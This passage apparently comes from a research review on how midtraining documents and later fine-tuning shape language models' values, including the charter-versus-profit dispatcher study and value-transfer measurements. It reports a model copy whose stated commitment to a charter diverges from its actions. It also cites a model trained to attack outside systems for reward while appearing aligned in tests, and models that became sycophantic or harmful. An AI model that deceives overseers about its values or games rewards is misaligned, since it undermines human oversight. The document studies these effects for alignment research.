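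These changes are in the expected direction. A dispatcher who always follows the charter gets 2 percent of the altered training set wrong, while one who maximises profit gets all of it right, so the examples now favour maximising profit. The small number of conflicting examples needed is more surprising. The agents in the corner maze needed a much larger share of contradicting levels, though in CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of levels made a large difference.

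In another version, 10 percent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 percent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Neither motive fits all of these examples, and most of the documents' effect disappeared.

The smallest Gemma model followed the charter in roughly a tenth of decisions, regardless of what it had read. When every example distinguished the two motives, it followed the charter about 95 percent of the time, so it was able to learn it.

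### A model that still endorses the charter

Baines and colleagues also questioned two of the GLM copies that had read about the charter. One had trained only on ambiguous examples, and the other had seen the 164 examples favouring profit. They quizzed both copies on the charter's rules, asked how they would choose a crew, and posed dilemmas from outside shipping. In one dilemma, a fairness policy promises the next order to one supplier, but another supplier is cheaper.

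When questioned, the two copies knew the rules equally well and expressed about the same preference for following rules over making money. Yet in the dispatching task, one followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the other 13 percent. A developer who only talked to the second copy would conclude that it was still committed to the charter.

The form of the examples may explain the gap. Each example answer only named a crew, so none indicated what the model should say about the charter. The documents could therefore continue to shape what it said in conversation while the examples changed its choices.

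Gemma models with 27 billion parameters followed the charter significantly more only when the prompt listed its rules. Telling them to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter by name, had no significant effect. Adding phrases to the training answers, such as a sign-off "under the Charter", also had no strong effect on a smaller Gemma model.

Other studies have found similar gaps. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that most research asks models what they would prefer without making them face the consequences. It cites Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), who found a substantial gap between models' stated values and their actions. Its own method requires models to perform the tasks they choose. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that earlier comparisons found stated and revealed preferences to diverge substantially. In *Training a misaligned reward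 seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that attacked outside systems in simulations to earn reward but appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader.

### Raising the price of the charter

In the main test, the crew the charter required cost on average about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew. The researchers also fixed this ratio at different values to see how much profit a model would give up. Copies that had read about the charter kept following it as the ratio rose if their examples were all ambiguous or all favoured the charter. After the 164 examples favouring profit, they followed it much less often as the ratio rose.

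A perfect profit maximiser would choose the cheapest crew however small the saving. The altered model may instead have been weighing price against the charter, or it may have failed to detect small differences in price. The second explanation is plausible because the researchers had widened the price differences in their examples after finding that models had trouble learning from narrow ones.

### When the documents wear off without any conflict

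The documents' effect can also disappear if a model trains for long enough on ambiguous examples. Jonathan Bostock, a co-author of the study, published a smaller pilot as jbostock in *Dispatch Coin/Charter model lineage*. He trained one copy of the 12-billion-weight Gemma on documents about the charter and another on documents about profit, using about 4 million tokens for each. He then trained both on the same 2,048 ambiguous examples, repeated up to 32 times.

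After eight passes, the copy that had read about the charter followed it in 75 percent of conflicts, and the copy that had read about profit followed it in 56 percent. After 16 passes, both followed it in 75 percent. Training all of the model's weights at a lower learning rate, instead of adding a small set of new weights, left the two copies at 57 and 54 percent. The examples were the same, so the training method affected how often the models followed the charter.

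The second pair of models had not fully learned either motive. They chose correctly in 99 percent of new cases where the charter and profit agreed. When the two conflicted, they followed the charter in more than 75 percent of cases that depended on which qualified crew had priority, but in only about a third of cases that depended on whether a crew qualified. A policy that uses part of the charter and part of the price list also fits ambiguous examples. jbostock ran each version only once and used far fewer documents than the main study, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

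### A danger and a remedy

If 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens, a few mistakes in a dataset could undo careful earlier training. A dataset could easily contain that many mistakes, since InstructGPT's contractors disagreed about the better answer in roughly a quarter of cases. But the 164 examples all favoured the same rival motive, while random mistakes would not consistently favour any motive and would probably do less harm. Mistakes with a common cause are a greater risk. For example, labellers might regularly overlook a rule when following it is expensive.

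Midtraining looks better on the email-agent test. Li and colleagues had tested what happens when some example conversations contradict the spec, and Baines and colleagues repeated this with their own contradictory answers. Without the documents, the Qwen2.5 model took harmful actions 44 percent of the time after entirely good examples and 65 percent of the time when 2 percent of the answers were bad. With the documents, the rates were 6 and 31 percent.

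The documents therefore gave substantial protection in both cases, but the bad answers raised the rate by more than 20 points with or without them. When 20 percent of the answers were bad, the model trained on the documents was as harmful as the original model. A Qwen3 model returned to its original rate only when 80 percent were bad.

Developers can use the same sensitivity by choosing the distinguishing examples deliberately. In the control copy of the larger Gemma, which had not been trained on documents about dispatchers, 164 examples favouring the charter raised charter-following from 43 to 85 percent. Training it instead on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter raised charter-following only to 75 percent. The documents worked better than the examples in GLM and equally well in the smaller Gemma. All three models followed the charter most often when trained on both.

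Writing a few hundred such examples costs much less than producing millions of tokens of documents. But developers need to know which rival motive to rule out, and to have cases where they can tell the right answer. That was easy here because the researchers had designed both motives. It would be much harder for the code checker, whose two candidate goals differ only on bugs that the engineer would miss.

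### Rules that no example showed

Documents would be most valuable for behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues omitted two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew (the weekly limit on runs and the tie-break based on deferrals) from the dispatching examples. The documents covered all seven. Every example now favoured the charter over profit, but only the other five rules decided the answers, so a dispatcher who knew just those five would match every example.

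All the copies followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without the documents. On cases that depended on the other two rules, the documents raised the rate at which GLM followed the charter from 19 to 53 percent, and the larger Gemma's rate from 26 to 37 percent. The models had evidently learned something about these two rules from the documents, but not enough to apply them reliably.

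Some of that learning came from worked cases in the documents. About half of the documents worked through a particular decision. In one memo, four crews are tied on the first two criteria, and the run goes to the crew with four deferrals because the others have fewer. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two rules with an equal amount of general description, the documents helped both models less.

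In one test, the 12-billion-weight Gemma was given documents without the worked cases for any rule, followed by only ambiguous examples. It followed the charter 37 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after the full set of documents and 22 percent after no documents. Removing worked cases from the profit documents made almost no difference. A model can probably apply "choose the cheapest crew" from a description more easily than an ordered list of seven tests.

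### A programming language that does not exist

The researchers ran a second study with an invented programming language, Python 4. Its documents described eight unusual coding rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND and OR in capitals. The later coding examples used only four of the rules. The table shows how often models applied the rules in problems that each tested one rule.

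| Model | Coding examples | Rules in the examples | Rules only in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 12 billion weights | None | 16% | 48% |
| | 256 | 81% | 25% |
| | 1,024 | 83% | 9% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | None | 39% | 60% |
| | 256 | 91% | 59% |
| | 1,024 | 88% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | None | 76% | 75% |
| | 256 | 90% | 68% |
| | 1,024 | 91% | 50% |

Fine-tuning taught the demonstrated rules and weakened the undemonstrated ones, although no example contradicted them. The documents still had some lasting effect, because models not trained on them almost never used those undemonstrated rules.

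This loss did not show up in ordinary coding scores. The models solved more problems after fine-tuning, including ones whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, but they almost always did so without using those rules. For example, a model might multiply two matrices with lists and loops instead of Python 4's built-in operator. The researchers at first thought the models were using the rules, and they warn others not to infer this from success at the task.

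### Reinforcement learning in place of imitation

Baines and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation using a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion weights. They trained its pretrained version on the documents, then added the resulting weight changes to the public chat version. Both methods used cases in which the charter and profit agreed.

After imitation, the copy trained on text about the charter followed it 40 percent of the time, against 20 percent for the control, in the paper's full results. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 percentage points, and both copies usually chose by profit, even though the reward was the same for either motive. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, and both copies already chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice.

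Letting the model reason in writing preserved more of the documents' effect, though reinforcement learning still reduced it slightly. In its reasoning, the model often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that it could have seen only in the documents. It then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It is unclear whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

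Reinforcement learning did not always weaken undemonstrated behaviour. A Gemma 4 model that could reason and run its code while writing Python 4 used the undemonstrated rules more often as this training went on. It still used them only about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 70 percent for the demonstrated rules.

### How close the experiments come to practice

Baines and colleagues caution that the largest AI companies probably use different and more effective methods. Their instruction tuning used about a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3's full post-training, and their main experiments did not include reasoning training or reinforcement learning from human feedback. They tested only a few families of models and usually trained each version once. Choosing a crew is also much simpler than most decisions that depend on a model's values.

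OpenAI's study of midtraining came closer to a large developer's methods because it imitated the company's production training, using a model similar to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on as many about systems that behave badly. The copies differed in the expected direction on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. They scored about the same on most chat tests, and on agentic tests neither differed significantly on average from a copy trained on no such documents.

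The documents in that study described fictional dilemmas rather than a developer's principles, so other kinds of documents might work better. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so its experiment did not test whether documents change what a model learns from later examples of good conduct, which is the main purpose of midtraining in the dispatcher and cheese studies.

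## Training on one value and measuring the others

The dispatcher study tracked two invented motives. Developers want a model to have many values at once, and training on one can change how the model handles the others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects on a large scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*.

One study reduced Anthropic's constitution to 66 values that a single reply can follow or violate. Examples include giving honest feedback on creative work, answering without moralising, and refusing to help anyone get around constitutional limits on power. The study then trained copies of four pretrained models, two from Olmo 3 and two from Qwen3, on one value at a time.

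### One value per copy

For preference training, Liu and colleagues collected pairs of answers from six public datasets and had a language model judge which answer in each pair better followed a given value. Only 49 values had enough pairs. The researchers trained with DPO on 4,000 pairs for each of these values, and used no pair for more than one value. For imitation training, they had a language model write 5,000 example answers per value, instructing it to put that value above everything else.

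The tests used ConflictScope, the method from *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2026) for writing scenarios where two values call for different actions. In one scenario, a gardener has read conflicting advice about pruning roses before the first frost and demands a clear yes or no. One of the two possible actions is to confidently recommend light pruning and say there is no need to ask a local expert. The tests included 11,188 scenarios, or about 340 for each value. Another language model scored how well each reply followed the value being measured, and the average is the tested model's score for that value, from 0 to 1.

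Let a be the score for value v₂ before training on value v₁, and a′ the score afterwards. The transfer from v₁ to v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises,

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A positive transfer is therefore the share of the remaining gap that training closed. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 0.1 of a gap of 0.4, so the transfer is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the original score, so the transfer is −0.5. Dividing falls by the remaining gap as well would exaggerate some of them. For example, a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 would count as −6 instead of −0.67.

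On average, training closed 26 to 42 percent of the gap for the target value, depending on the model and method. Other values changed less, but still considerably. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, preference training had an average transfer of 0.33 to the target value and changed other values by an average of 0.18, up or down. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79 percent of the model's score for another.

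Every scenario makes two values compete, so the scores measure which value the model puts first. If the score for a value falls, the model may still act on that value when nothing competes with it.

### Helpful and harmful side effects

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight open models on 15 values, ranging from empathy and honesty to deception and violence. Training on one value also increased related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but training on each of the 15 values made the models more validating and sycophantic, and their language more humanlike.

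Because even training on deception or violence had this last effect, it probably comes from something the training runs had in common, such as the source datasets or the algorithm. The value labels were also rough. People who checked a sample of answers found the intended value in 77 percent of them, but in only 38 percent of those labelled as empathetic. Arora and colleagues suggest that annotators overlook empathy because they expect it from every chatbot.

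Other evidence suggests that warmth can have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues cite Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models made substantially more errors and became more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

The size of the side effects also depends on how developers produce the intended change. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) steered four models towards security, or away from power, pleasure or excitement, and tracked 56 values. Interventions that changed the target equally could differ in how closely other values moved together. But when the models were steered with prompts, the measure of this linkage ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15, so the differences were modest.

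### Predicting side effects from similarity

Developers would like to predict how training on one value will affect a model's other values. Liu and colleagues tested whether it mainly affects similar values. They measured the similarity of every pair of values in several ways and used Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, to compare each measure with the transfer scores. ρ is 1 if two lists have the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated.

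One measure compared the values' written descriptions, using a text-embedding model that turned each description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings had similar lists. Another measure compared the language model's internal activity. The language model wrote some answers that followed a value and some that opposed it, and the difference in average activity between the two sets gave a direction called that value's persona vector.

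| Predictor of transfer | ρ |
|---|---|
| Similarity of written descriptions | 0.05 |
| Similarity of internal activity, best methods | 0.45 |
| Ceiling for any measure of similarity | 0.89 |
| Transfer in another model trained by the same method | 0.87 to 0.94 |

The ceiling is below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, but training on one value may change a second value more than training on the second changes the first. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling by comparing the real scores with a version that ignores direction.

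Squaring ρ gives the share of the variation in rank that a measure accounts for, which is about 0.3 percent for descriptions, 20 percent for internal activity and 79 percent at the ceiling. Most of the pattern is therefore unexplained, and noise cannot be the main reason, because separately trained models agree closely. Computing the persona vectors from the actual preference pairs brought no significant improvement.

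The result for descriptions means that the wording of a value in a constitution is a poor guide to what training on that value will change. When Liu and colleagues gave the same text-embedding model example answers instead of descriptions, its predictions improved substantially, though they remained worse than those from internal activity. Much of the missing information seems to be in how a model acts on a value. But a text-embedding model has a limited ability to interpret text, and none of the five methods they compared used a capable language model to forecast the effects.

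A smaller pilot with nine prohibitions had similar results. *may research note* reports a correlation of about 0.32 for predictions based on internal activity, compared with 0.63 for predictions based on training a different model. The best way to predict side effects in a large model may currently be to train a small one on the same data.

Persona vectors also helped predict how firmly a model holds a set of values. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values. They then added a reply to the conversation that violated one of these values, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models returned to their values more often when the persona vectors for those values were more similar to each other (ρ = 0.43). The similarity of the values' written descriptions had no significant relationship with how often models returned to them.

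### What the models have in common

The models organise the 66 values in similar ways. Liu and colleagues found that the similarities between persona vectors had an average correlation of 0.84 across models. They computed these vectors before training on any value, so the agreement doesn't come from the value-specific training data. Some of it could come from the prompts, because every model received the same instructions for following or opposing a value. Still, the agreement suggests that models from different developers share an inductive bias about which values belong together, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

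Agreement on the transfer scores themselves averaged 0.76, but it depended heavily on the training method. It was 0.87 or above between different models trained by the same method, but only 0.60 to 0.69 between the two methods applied to the same model. For example, the side effects of preference training in the 7-billion-weight Olmo model matched those of preference training in the larger Qwen model (0.92) much more closely than those of imitation training in Olmo itself (0.65).

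Models trained by the same method also learned from identical examples. If the answers that best follow some value are also unusually cautious, every model can learn to be cautious. The closest agreement therefore reflects shared data as well as shared inductive bias. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Llama and Gemma reward models kept different preferences after identical preference training, because transfer measures how a score changes, not its starting value.

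### Imitation comes first

Liu and colleagues' two methods used different examples, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared several algorithms on the same preference data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, saved copies throughout training, and tested those copies with 550 questions about 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Drift is the change in the average probability of each stance.

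A stance only roughly indicates a value. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that opposition to immigration counts the same whether the reasons are economic or cultural.

Imitation training changed the models' stances early and strongly. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and got close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the same model's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both datasets were made mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so the stances were a by-product.

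Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference algorithms to the models. The first was PPO, a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the second was DPO. The third, SimPO, drops the starting model from the formula and scores an answer y by its average log-probability per token:

s(y) = (β / |y|) · log π(y | x),

where |y| is the answer's length. It then trains the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin.

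Training on UltraFeedback and another popular preference dataset mostly left stances close to where they were after imitation. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance, so the labels contain little information about it. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and labelled the supportive answer as better. The table shows how much each algorithm changed the smallest Llama model's probability of giving a supportive answer.

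| Algorithm | UltraFeedback, abortion | UltraFeedback, immigration | UltraFeedback, climate change | Opposed pairs, immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.15 |

A rise of 0.27 is not negligible, though Bhatia and colleagues call the drifts on ordinary data minimal. Their explanation fits DPO, which hardly moved support on immigration until the paired responses took opposing positions on it, but not SimPO, which moved support slightly less on those pairs than on UltraFeedback. The DPO result helps explain why preference training had large effects for Liu and colleagues, who selected pairs with a clear difference in the target value.

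### The same labels, three different models

The last column of the table is direct evidence of underdetermination. The starting model and the labels were the same, yet support for immigration rose by 0, 15 or 53 percentage points.

One reason is that no pair included a neutral answer. Suppose one model supports immigration in 36 percent of its answers, opposes it in 4 percent and stays neutral in 60 percent. Another supports it in 90 percent, opposes it in 10 percent and is never neutral. In both models, supportive answers are nine times as common as opposing ones. DPO's formula depends only on this ratio and the same ratio in the starting model, so both models fit the labels equally well. Adding pairs that compare supportive answers with neutral ones would distinguish the two models.

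The labels also don't determine how far the ratio should move. They always favor the supportive answer, so, as with Olmo 3's preference pairs, the size of the change depends on the developers' choices, including how long they train and any penalty they set for moving away from the starting model. Bhatia and colleagues found that PPO moved the model further when they weakened its penalty, so part of the difference between the algorithms comes from their settings.

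The starting model mattered too. When Bhatia and colleagues reversed the preference labels to favour opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which had been rare after imitation training.

### Tracing a value to its data

Olmo 3's developers published its training data and a copy of the model from every stage, so researchers can look for the source of a change in its values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model and fell during DPO. Their fuller account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), describes a test with almost 44,000 requests, each of which made the model choose implicitly between two of 265 values. Values changed least in the final training stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers a program could check.

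Sun and colleagues then tried to predict the changes during DPO without training a model. Their estimate for value v is

predicted change in v = average of [h(preferred) − h(rejected)] · u_v,

where h is the starting model's internal activity on an answer and u_v is the direction that represents v. The predicted order of the changes had a correlation of 0.741 with the real one.

This looks far better than the 0.45 for predicting transfer, but most of the changes came from Olmo refusing fewer requests after DPO. For many of the values, the highest-scoring answers in the test were refusals, so the method may have detected only a general tendency to refuse. The researchers wrote a new test without refusals, and values still tended to move together on it. They call their overall results somewhat inconclusive.

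Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on a dataset of preferences about harmlessness, and it became less safe even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. They explain that even the preferred answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. In another experiment, they reversed the labels on 16,000 of Olmo's own preference pairs. The reversed labels, which favoured refusal, changed Olmo's values more than the original labels did. As in *Value Drifts*, strengthening an existing tendency was easier than reversing it.

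The text of the training examples was sometimes enough to predict the changes, but not for a dataset of faulty code. Text embeddings of that dataset reflected only harmless programming questions, while the language model's internal activity predicted with moderate accuracy that some safety-related values would fall. This drop is similar to the broad misalignment that insecure code can cause, but milder.

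Tracing a change to individual examples can also fail to explain it. After DPO, Olmo began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs, and the most influential training pair favoured complying over refusing. But the pair with the strongest influence in the opposite direction favoured refusing, and the ranking doesn't explain why the first kind had the greater effect. One percent of a dataset gave similar predictions to the whole, which suggests that many examples each had a small influence.

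Searching the data can still reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. Ai2, which develops Olmo, describes a method built with the AI company Goodfire that predicted that Olmo would become more willing to comply with harmful requests. The method also identified a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write these stories.
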